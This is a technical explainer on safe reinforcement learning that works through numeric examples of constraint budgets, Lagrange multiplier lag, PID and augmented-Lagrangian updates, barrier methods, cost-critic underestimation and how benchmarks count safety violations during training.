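Suppose the shortcut has a bonus of 10 and a safety cost of 5, the detour has a bonus of 4 and no safety cost, and the budget is 1. The multiplier starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. Assume the bonuses don't fade and the robot uses one route for a whole epoch (a batch of episodes between two updates). It picks the route with the higher value after the penalty, or the detour if the two are equal.

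| Epoch | Multiplier | Value of the shortcut | Route | Cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Shortcut | +4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8 | Shortcut | +4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6 | Shortcut | +4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4 | Detour | −1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4.5 | Shortcut | +4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Detour | −1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 3 | Detour | −1 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.5 | Detour | −1 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 4 | Detour | −1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.5 | Shortcut | +4 |

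The robot exceeds its safety budget by a total of 12 before it first takes the detour. After that, it takes the shortcut in one epoch out of five. Its average cost over this period meets the budget, but the cost in each shortcut epoch is five times the budget.

With both bonuses doubled, to 20 and 8, the balancing multiplier is 2.4. The multiplier still rises by only 0.4 per epoch, so the robot takes the shortcut six times in a row and the total excess doubles to 24. This happens because the multiplier, unless it hits zero, equals the step size times the sum of all past excesses. Climbing from zero to a balancing value $\lambda^*$ therefore takes a total excess of $\lambda^*/\eta$. A larger exploration bonus raises $\lambda^*$, so the agent does more damage before the multiplier reaches it.

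A larger step would shorten the climb, but real policies change gradually. While the cost is above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the cost climbs back over. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed such cycles in a simulated four-legged robot, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They explain them with an equation for a simplified problem, in which training minimises a loss over parameters $x$ while holding a constraint $g(x)$ at zero:

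$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \eta\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the limit, and the matrix $A$, which depends on the curvature of the loss and the constraint, acts as friction. With too little friction, the cost oscillates around the limit. Stooke and colleagues add that proofs of convergence for the standard method require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations of the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

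### When the bonus fades or comes back

A multiplier tuned for a large bonus is too high once the bonus has faded. Suppose the shortcut's bonus drops from 10 to 7 when the multiplier is at 1.2. The balancing value is now 0.6, but the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per detour epoch. The robot takes the detour seven times in a row before it tries the shortcut again, up from four before the drop. The robot errs toward safety during this time, but a tight budget makes the recovery slow because the multiplier can fall by at most the step size times the budget in one epoch.

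The robot can exceed its safety cost limit again if the bonus rises late in training. For example, discovering a room behind the vases may raise the shortcut's bonus from 5 back to 10. If the multiplier has settled near its old balancing value of 0.2, the robot takes the shortcut for three epochs in a row and exceeds the limit by 12 again.

A designer who lowers the bonus weight $\beta$ on a schedule can partly avoid the lag by having the algorithm lower $\lambda$ at the same time. If the bonus is the only reward, halving $\beta$ halves the balancing multiplier, so the algorithm can halve $\lambda$ too. If there is also a task reward, this correction is only approximate.

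Stooke and colleagues address the scale problem more generally. Multiplying all rewards by 10 does not change the best policy within the budget, but it multiplies $\lambda^*$ by 10, so the starting multiplier and every step size must grow with it. They rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 gives the two equal influence. When they scaled the rewards of one navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10, training runs with this correction were nearly identical, while those without it differed greatly. They kept the scale fixed within each run, so the experiment did not test a fading bonus, though they note that the balance between reward and cost can also shift during training.

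Normalisation, which divides a signal by its recent spread, has a similar effect. *SafeDojo* normalises reward and cost separately before the multiplier combines them. Normalising the whole reward, including the bonus, keeps $\lambda^*$ steadier as the bonus shrinks. Normalising only the bonus is riskier because it undoes the fading, so a nearly exhausted bonus keeps its full weight relative to the task reward. The multiplier update should still use the raw cost, since the budget is in raw units.

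Some algorithms also adjust the exploration weight automatically. SAC-λ, in Yang and colleagues' work on guided safe exploration, learns one weight that keeps the policy's randomness near a target and another that keeps the cost within the budget. The two adjustments can work against each other. If the safety penalty makes the robot's choices more predictable than the target allows, the algorithm raises the reward for randomness, which may then require a higher safety weight.

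### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers have long used PID controllers to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set level. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative: the controller responds to the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate of change. The standard multiplier uses only the sum. Stooke and colleagues add the other two terms. With $e_k = \hat C_k - d$ as the excess in epoch $k$, their rule is

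$$I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + e_k),$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\, \hat C_k - \hat C_{k-1})\big).$$

Each of the three constants $K$ sets the strength of one term. The proportional term adds friction to the spring equation, which damps the swings. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit, and has no effect when the cost is falling.

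Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots in Safety Gym. A high $K_I$ on its own also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations in cost while keeping returns high. Across four tasks, it reduced the total amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training for every $K_I$ below 0.1. In one task, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

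Even with a proportional term, the sum of excesses must still build up. Once the cost has settled at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so $K_I I$ must supply the whole multiplier, and the sum must have reached $\lambda^*/K_I$. In the shortcut example with $K_P = 0.2$ and $K_I = 0.1$, the robot takes the detour after exceeding the limit once instead of three times. The measured cost is then zero, the multiplier drops, and the robot goes back to the shortcut. It exceeds the limit in epochs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, five times in ten epochs, the same as under the standard rule. Damping helps more when the agent's behaviour changes gradually, but a high initial bonus still leads to excess cost while the sum builds up, unless the designer starts the sum above zero.

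Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID control and a standard multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, the average cost during training was lower with PID control (13.7 against 16.7), but the 99th percentile was higher (83 against 64). *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* tested trained policies on ten tasks. PID control reduced the number of tasks over the cost limit from four to three for one learning algorithm but raised it from two to five for another.

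*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the idea with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The standard and PID rules are special cases of this controller. A changing exploration bonus is one of these disturbances, which makes the method attractive here, but it has so far been tested only in simulation.

### Augmented Lagrangians

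An augmented Lagrangian combines the multiplier with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use the form

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\big[J_c(\pi) - d\,\big]_+^2 .$$

Above the budget, each additional unit of cost has weight $\lambda + \kappa \times \text{excess}$. This weight increases with the excess during the policy update itself, before the multiplier $\lambda$ has changed. Wolf and colleagues use the quadratic penalty without a multiplier, which leaves a small permanent excess. Here the multiplier gradually replaces the penalty and removes that excess, so $\kappa$ doesn't have to be enormous.

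In the shortcut example, suppose the robot can choose the best mixture of routes in each epoch. With $\kappa = 1$ and a multiplier of 0, the effective weight on cost reaches 1.2 when the excess is 1.2, so the expected cost in the first epoch is 2.2 instead of 5. With a step size of 0.1, the excess then shrinks by a tenth per epoch. The total excess over all epochs is still 12, but no epoch exceeds the budget by more than 1.2, and the robot doesn't swing between routes.

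If the step size equals $\kappa$, the multiplier reaches 1.2 after one epoch and the total excess is only 1.2. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) links the step size to $\kappa$ this way, with a penalty that also grows during training. It combines this with a reward for policy entropy and a cost limit of just 0.1. Sharing the parameter makes the multiplier sensitive to noise. With $\kappa = 10$, an error of 1 in the measured cost moves the multiplier by 10. *CSPO* (2026) warns that this link can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate, so $\kappa$ needs tuning for each task.

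A common variant sets the weight to $\max(0,\, \lambda + \kappa(J_c - d))$ whether the cost $J_c$ is above or below the limit $d$. *CSPO* notes that the quadratic penalty then takes effect before any violation. With $d = 1$, $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\kappa = 10$, the weight becomes positive at a cost of 0.88 and rises to 1.2 at the limit. This helps only if the multiplier $\lambda$ is already above zero, and it usually isn't at the start of training.

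Ding and colleagues keep the multiplier's step size separate from $\kappa$ and add a term proportional to the latest change in cost. Over many epochs these changes sum to the current cost minus the initial one, so the term works much like the proportional part of PID control. They report better reward and constraint satisfaction than rival methods in simulations of balancing, arm movement and four-legged walking. A policy for assembling gears also worked on a real robot without further training, and it reduced the peak contact force. Their convergence theorem applies to the end of training and does not bound how much the agent exceeds the cost limit before then.

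Other comparisons support this. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports fewer violations during training across eight tasks with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each state. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds steadier multipliers with the augmented Lagrangian. In its Safety Gym timing test, adding the quadratic term to a standard algorithm did not slow training.

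### Log barriers and the need for a safe start

The methods so far can start from a policy that is over the budget, because the excess is just an input to their updates. A log barrier cannot. It replaces the multiplier with the logarithm of the unspent budget:

$$J(\pi) + \mu \log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

As the cost $J_c$ approaches $d$, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, and beyond $d$ it is undefined. The weight on the cost is $\mu/(d - J_c)$, which depends only on the current policy, so it does not lag behind changes in the policy.

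With $\mu = 0.1$, the best mixture in the shortcut example leaves 0.083 of the budget unused, and the weight on the safety cost at that mixture is exactly 1.2. Doubling both bonuses halves the unused budget to 0.042, while lowering the shortcut's bonus to 7 instead doubles it to 0.167. In all three cases, the robot stays within the budget if it starts within it and no training step takes it over the limit.

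The algorithm in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses sampled episodes to estimate how far the current policy's expected cost is below the limit. It then uses a cautious lower bound on that margin to restrict the size of each update. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy during training satisfies the constraint. The guarantee applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

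The proof requires a known starting policy with some budget to spare, such as always taking the detour in the robot example. It also assumes that a policy close to the limit can always move away from it, and that the agent learns from enough episodes. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for a leading method that guarantees only that the average violation is zero.

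Much of the training data is needed near the safety cost limit, because the number of episodes required for an equally accurate update grows as the inverse fourth power of the remaining margin. Halving the margin therefore requires sixteen times as many episodes. An exploration bonus pushes the robot towards this limit. Ni and Kamgarpour analyse a fixed reward, so their guarantee that training finds a nearly optimal policy does not directly cover a bonus that changes as the robot learns.

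In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid-world experiment, two other methods also stayed safe throughout training, but only with hand-tuned step sizes. One was IPO, an earlier log-barrier method with a fixed step size.

### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, modify the barrier so that training can start on either side of the limit. With $g = J_c - d$ as the excess, their method, PCPO, subtracts the penalty

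$$\varphi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2},\\[4pt] \tau g - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Well inside the budget, this penalty is an ordinary log barrier. Very close to the limit, it becomes a straight line that continues past the limit. The weight on cost therefore rises as the budget runs out but never exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau = 10$, the weight is 0.2 when 0.5 units of the budget remain, 1 when 0.1 units remain, and 10 when 0.01 units remain, and it stays at 10 from there on, even past the limit.

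This cap matters when the bonus is large. With $\tau = 2$, PCPO's penalty keeps the robot in the shortcut example within the budget. If both bonuses double, the balancing weight of 2.4 exceeds the cap, and the robot takes the shortcut every time. A standard multiplier would eventually rise high enough to prevent this, but PCPO's weight stays at 2. A designer therefore has to choose $\tau$ based on the highest bonus of the whole run.

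PCPO also adds an exploration bonus, called a constraint-aware intrinsic reward. The bonus is large when an action's effect on the expected cost is large relative to the policy's distance from the cost limit, and a gate turns it on only when the policy is near that limit. It is meant to help the policy learn where the limit lies rather than visit new states. Since good policies often end up close to the limit, the bonus may stay active late in training, unlike a bonus based on visit counts, which fades.

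The formula uses the absolute value of an action's effect on cost, so an action that greatly raises the cost can earn as large a bonus as one that greatly lowers it. The preprint of the same work, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), states that the bonus applies only when the change in policy reduces cost. The final version omits that sentence but still claims that the bonus does not reward unsafe behaviour.

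The main experiments trained four simulated walking robots under speed limits, with six runs each. The budget was half the cost that a robot incurred without a constraint. The table gives average return first and average cost second, for PCPO, a standard multiplier method (TRPO-Lag), IPO and an adaptive penalty method (EPO):

| Robot (budget) | PCPO | TRPO-Lag | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 / 239 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,119 / 218 |
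| Walker (333) | 3,572 / 313 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,672 / 318 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 / 449 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,966 / 505 | 2,975 / 442 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 / 432 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,835 / 476 | 2,680 / 429 |

Only PCPO and EPO kept their average cost within the budget for all four robots, and PCPO's returns were 20% to 40% higher than EPO's. The comparison tests the barrier and the bonus together, so it doesn't show how much the bonus contributes.

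Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that PCPO accumulates less violation than multiplier methods from any starting policy, and that the gap grows with training. The theorem is too strong as stated, because a multiplier method that starts well within the budget and never exceeds it has no violations for PCPO to reduce.

### A multiplier that follows the worst episodes

The standard update responds only to the average cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes:

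$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon[W] - d)\big).$$

Here $W$ is a list of the most recent episode costs. If the robot takes the shortcut in one episode out of five, its average cost is 1, but the worst fifth of its episodes cost 5 each. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the multiplier therefore keeps rising until the robot takes the shortcut at most once in 25 episodes.

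At the start of the shortcut example, every episode costs 5, so the average and the tail are equal and both the old and new rules raise the multiplier by 0.4. The rules differ later. Costly episodes also stay on the list for a while after the robot switches to the detour, which delays its return to the shortcut.

An earlier algorithm, WCSAC, adjusts its multiplier using a neural network's estimate of the tail cost. If that estimate is too low early in training, the penalty stays too low. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* avoids this by adjusting the multiplier with observed costs. Its policy update still relies on a network that predicts the distribution of costs. The error in the resulting tail estimate is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\delta$ is the typical error of the predicted distribution and $\varepsilon$ is the share of worst episodes included in the tail. A smaller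 $\varepsilon$ therefore requires more accurate predictions.

The algorithm needs no safe starting policy. It rewards policy entropy and adds random noise when training the several networks that estimate reward, which keeps their estimates different. It has no novelty bonus, so its results don't show how well a tail-based multiplier works when such a bonus fades.

On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trained policies whose average cost was within the limit every time and was the lowest of the six algorithms on seven tasks. Its caution sometimes reduced the reward. In one circling task it earned 46.7, while a standard multiplier method earned 69.6 and also had a lower cost. With updates based on the plain average ($\varepsilon = 1$), the cost often stayed around or above the limit, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ reduced it. In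 a driving simulator with random traffic and a much stricter limit of 0.1, none of the algorithms met the limit.

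## Whether the budget holds in early training

Whether a training run respects its cost budget depends on what it means for the constraint to hold. Suppose a robot may break two vases per episode and trains for ten episodes, with these costs:

$$6,\; 5,\; 3,\; 1,\; 1,\; 0,\; 0,\; 1,\; 1,\; 1.$$

To keep things simple, assume that each episode's actual cost $C_k$ equals $J_k$, the expected cost of the policy in that episode.

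### Five meanings of "the constraint holds"

| Where the constraint has to hold | Condition | Result for the ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of training | $J_n \le d$ | Holds: the last policy costs 1 |
| On average over training | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k J_k \le d$ | Holds: the average is 1.9 |
| As a sum of overspends, with no cancelling | $\sum_k [J_k - d]_+ = 0$ | Fails: the sum is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
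| In every episode, with probability $1-\delta$ | $P(C_k \le d \text{ for all } k) \ge 1-\delta$ | This run fails: three episodes go over |
| At every step | no step breaks a vase | Fails: 19 steps break one |

The average has the same weakness as the cost rate, because cautious episodes offset costly ones. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls this "error cancellations". *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that the oscillations of multiplier methods can cause these cancellations in practice.

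Theorists usually allow some overspending but require the total to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Efroni and colleagues prove such a bound for two algorithms that solve a new planning problem before each episode, without letting underspending in some episodes cancel overspending in others. For their two multiplier methods, they could only prove a bound that allows this cancelling. Müller and colleagues later proved a bound without cancelling for an efficient multiplier method. Their algorithm rewards policy entropy and shrinks the multiplier slightly at each update, which reduces oscillation.

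These bounds do little to limit overspending early in training. The bound of Efroni and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so it allows half of the total overspend to fall in the first quarter of training. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is $\sqrt{S B T^4 n}$ for $S$ states, up to $B$ possible next states, $T$ steps per episode and $n$ episodes. With 100 states, two possible next states and 50 steps, it exceeds the largest possible total overspend until about episode 500,000.

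A probabilistic guarantee needs a stated time span. If each episode independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget, the chance of no violation in 100 episodes is only 37%. For a 95% chance of no violation in 1,000 episodes, the risk per episode must be at most about 0.005%. Setting $\delta$ to zero requires the cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate problem from limiting the expected cost.

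*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a constraint under which the agent stays among safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. A cost budget can enforce this if every step outside the safe states costs 1 and the expected total per episode is at most $\delta$. Any episode in which the agent leaves the safe states then costs at least 1, so the probability of leaving is at most $\delta$. However, meeting the constraint doesn't guarantee meeting the budget. With $\delta = 0.01$, a robot that leaves in 1% of episodes and then stays outside for 300 steps meets the constraint, but its expected cost is 3.

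A limit on every step suits harms that later caution cannot make up for. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links such limits during training to planetary exploration and healthcare. A per-step limit can be stricter or looser than an episode budget. A robot that breaks one vase per episode meets a budget of two but violates a ban on breakages. A robot hand that never presses too hard at any step may still wear out an object over a long episode.

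### Why early cost estimates are too low

A lagging multiplier is one reason the agent exceeds its budget early in training. Another is the cost critic, a neural network that predicts the safety cost still to come after each action. The algorithm uses these predictions to decide which actions to make less likely. Before training, the network's weights are random, so its predictions contain no information about vases. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* states that its own method does not effectively control the safety cost incurred during data collection while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

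The critic's errors also tend to make costs look too low. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Each estimate is right on average, but an agent trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lower one. At least one estimate is 4 in three cases out of four, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 4.5. The Bellman equation then carries this error back to earlier states, whose estimates are computed from later ones.

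If more data reduces the critic's errors from 1 to 0.1, the gap between the estimate and the true value shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. The bias is therefore largest where the agent has little data, which is also where an exploration bonus sends it.

When the critic underestimates cost, the multiplier has to rise further before the robot changes its route. In the shortcut example, suppose the critic estimates the shortcut's cost at 3 when it is really 5. The multiplier then has to reach 2, instead of 1.2, before the detour looks as good as the shortcut. With a step size of 0.1, the robot takes the shortcut for the first five epochs instead of three, and its total excess cost before the first detour rises from 12 to 20.

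### Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training. They checked two existing algorithms: the PID multiplier method and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget. For each, they compared the critic's estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost during training.

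Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) addresses this problem by adding an intrinsic cost, which the agent computes itself. It works like a count-based exploration bonus in reverse, with the cost rising as a state more closely resembles those where the agent has already caused harm.

MICE stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, after compressing each one into a shorter list of numbers. For a new state $s$, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes

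$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state. If all ten lie at a distance of 0.03, the intrinsic cost is about 2.3. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The algorithm then normalises these values.

The cost critic learns from the sum

$$c^E + \beta\, c^I + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a'),$$

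where $c^E$ is the cost the designer defined and $Q_C(s',a')$ is the critic's estimate for the next state and action. Here $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic cost, not on an exploration bonus. MICE raises $\beta$ when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in sampled episodes and lowers it when they are above. It also multiplies $\beta$ at each update by a factor that shrinks as training goes on. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gao and colleagues used, this factor is 0.99 at the first update and 0.37 at the hundredth.

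The extra cost needs to fade because a permanent one would leave the agent too cautious. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct costs, but only if there are finitely many states and actions, the critic stores each value in a table, and the agent visits every state and action infinitely often. Their experiments used neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

MICE also limits how far each update can move the policy, so that the stored states remain relevant. Gao and colleagues give a worst-case bound for the policy after an update:

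$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the total expected intrinsic cost, $\varphi$ is the size of the permitted policy change and $\epsilon$ is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on cost in any state. The term $I$ makes the bound tighter than CPO's. But with their settings of $\varphi = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows an excess of about 140 before $I$ is subtracted, compared with a budget of 25. The bound therefore does not establish that training stays within the budget.

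The experiments provide better support. Gao and colleagues trained wheeled and sliding robots on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and walking or running robots on four tasks with speed limits. They ran each method six times, for 10 million steps each time, with a cost limit of 25. They compared MICE with the PID method, an update method called CUP, and two methods that add the remaining budget to the state, Saute and Simmer.

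On the navigation tasks, MICE reduced violations while earning similar or higher rewards. On the speed-limit tasks, Gao and colleagues report no violations at any point in training, meaning that the average cost stayed below the limit of 25, though individual episodes could still have exceeded it. They plot average cost against training steps but don't total the cost above the limit, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

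Simply inflating the cost estimates did not work as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agents earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They also trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, which reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

MICE starts with an empty memory, so it adds no intrinsic cost before a robot hits its first vase. Later in training, a new kind of hazard may not resemble anything in the memory. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive. They also say the memory stops agents from forgetting old hazards, but it holds only unsafe states from the previous policy, so a long safe period could empty it.

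### Cost during training in recent benchmarks

Most benchmark tables compare trained policies. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, also measured how much the algorithms overspent on the way there. Their benchmark has eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, and each training run lasts 500 million steps. They define cumulative violation as

$$\frac{1}{d\,(t_1-t_0)}\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

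where $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps of training. This is the average overspend as a share of the budget, with no cancelling. For the ten episodes above, it is $8/(2\times 10) = 0.4$.

Tomilin and colleagues report this measure for four algorithms on the easiest level, averaged over ten runs with a budget of 25. In a task where a humanoid robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit, all four trained policies met the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. P3O, which penalises budget violations, exceeded the budget by an average of more than 100% over the whole run.

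P3O also learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of the eight tasks, but had the highest cumulative violation on all but one. PID control violated the limit less than the standard multiplier on every task where either method violated it. Comparing only the trained policies would have hidden much of this difference.

All four algorithms noticeably exceeded the budget when a robot had to push a block past hazards or circle inside a boundary. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an algorithm must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. In two other tasks, all four stayed within the budget throughout, but so did an algorithm that ignored cost, so those tasks do not test safety at this level.

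Like the cost rate, this measure can hide overspending at the start of a long run. If an agent overspends by ten times its budget for the first 5 million steps and never again, its cumulative violation over 500 million steps is only 0.1. Reporting the overspend separately for the first 1% and the first 10% of training would reveal the early violations.

Driving experiments show how far training and test results can diverge. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* compares its method, COX-Q, with several others in simulated traffic. ORAC explores actions that might earn more reward or cost less, without limiting the cost of collecting data. COX-Q adds such a limit. CAL, from *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses cautious cost estimates and was designed partly to reduce violations during training. The table gives collisions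 and off-road events during training first, and collisions in 2,000 test episodes second:

| Scenario | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 / 186 | 3,215 / 97 | 1,665 / 99 |
| Intersection | 739 / 23 | 3,589 / 18 | 1,123 / 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 / 36 | 3,837 / 28 | 1,794 / 21 |

Of the three methods, CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios but the most collisions in testing. Both results matter when training a real car. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

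### What exploration itself adds

Few studies isolate the effect of an intrinsic reward on early violations. A direct test would train the same algorithm with and without a novelty bonus and compare budget violations early in training. Yang and Spaan ran SAC-λ both ways, but they compared coverage and the safety of the trained policies. The experiments with MICE, CRAX and COX-Q do not test a novelty bonus.

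The closest evidence comes from tests that removed exploration from COX-Q. On the speed-limit tasks, ORAC-style optimistic exploration and COX-Q's own version both raised safety costs during training, although COX-Q kept them below the budget. It controlled costs best in the middle and late phases of training. On navigation tasks with scattered hazards, removing exploration made little difference. The critics underestimated costs early on, and the agents exceeded the limit either way.

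This suggests that poor cost estimates can cause early violations even without an added incentive to explore. It doesn't show that a novelty bonus would be harmless, because optimism favours actions that might earn high task reward, whereas a novelty bonus rewards visits to unfamiliar states whether or not they help with the task.

### Exempt warm-up periods

The driving counts leave out the first 5,120 of 512,000 training steps. That is only 1% of the run, but it is when the critics have the least data. All methods get the same exemption, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but the counts understate how many unsafe events an engineer would see when training from scratch.

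A warm-up can be justified because an algorithm may need data before its first update. Engineers can collect this data in a simulator, from a cautious human operator or with a safe prior policy. ActSafe, an algorithm that gradually enlarges a set of policies known to be safe, also starts with a warm-up. But if an untrained agent collects the data in the real environment, any damage it causes is real, even if the reported results exclude the warm-up.

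A paper that claims safety during learning should therefore report the length of any exempt period, how the data were collected and the cost incurred. In the ten-episode run, exempting the first three episodes removes the entire overspend of 8, because the other seven all stay within the budget. However, the robot breaks 14 of its 19 vases during those first three episodes.

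## Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Agents exceed the cost budget early in training partly because they underestimate costs. A cautious agent can add a margin of error to each cost estimate and plan as if the higher figure were true. In problems with finitely many states and actions, this margin can be calculated statistically. Adding the same margin to the estimated reward gives the agent a reason to explore. With high probability, algorithms that do both can keep the policy within the cost budget in every episode. They need a safe policy to start from, and they explore faster when that policy's cost is further below the budget.

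### One margin of error, used twice

Suppose an agent has taken an action $N$ times in some state, with average reward $\hat r$ and average cost $\hat c$. With high probability, the true averages lie within a margin $\beta_N$ of these estimates, and the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Optimism and pessimism both plan with the upper end of the interval:

$$\bar r = \hat r + \beta_N, \qquad \bar c = \hat c + \beta_N.$$

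Take $\beta_N = 1/\sqrt N$ for simplicity. After 25 tries with an average reward of 0.6 and an average cost of 0.1, the agent plans with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3. After 100 tries with the same averages, it plans with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2.

The agent adds the count-based exploration bonus to the reward and a penalty for the same lack of data to the cost. Both are largest for actions the agent has hardly tried, but the bonus encourages it to try them and the penalty discourages it.

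A Lagrange multiplier shows how the two combine. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$ and each unit of cost has price $\lambda$, the action is worth

$$(\hat r + \alpha\beta_N) - \lambda(\hat c + \beta_N) = \hat r - \lambda\hat c + (\alpha-\lambda)\,\beta_N.$$

Uncertainty makes an action more attractive if $\alpha$ is above $\lambda$ and less attractive if $\alpha$ is below $\lambda$. A large $\alpha$ therefore encourages exploration, but it doesn't make any additional policy satisfy the pessimistic cost constraint.

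### How slack limits the first tries

Suppose a robot makes one choice per episode. A known action costs nothing. A new action has an estimated cost of 0.1, no action can cost more than 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. If the robot takes the new action with probability $p$, pessimism requires

$$p \times \min\left(1,\; 0.1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right) \le 0.2.$$

| Tries so far | Highest plausible cost | Largest permitted $p$ |
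|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 |

Before the first try, the robot has no cost estimate, so it has to assume the maximum cost of 1. It can still try the action in one episode out of five, because the known action it uses in the other four has zero cost. If the estimate stays at 0.1 and the robot always tries the action with the largest permitted probability, it needs about 146 episodes on average to collect 100 tries.

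The difference between the limit and the cost of the known policy is the slack. With a known cost $c_0$, a limit $d$ and a highest plausible cost $u$ above the limit, the largest permitted probability is

$$p = \frac{d-c_0}{u-c_0}.$$

If the known action has a safety cost of 0.18 instead of 0, the robot can at first try the new action only once in 41 episodes. Collecting 100 tries then takes about 564 episodes. If the known action has a cost of exactly 0.2, the robot can't try an action that might have a higher cost, however large the exploration bonus is.

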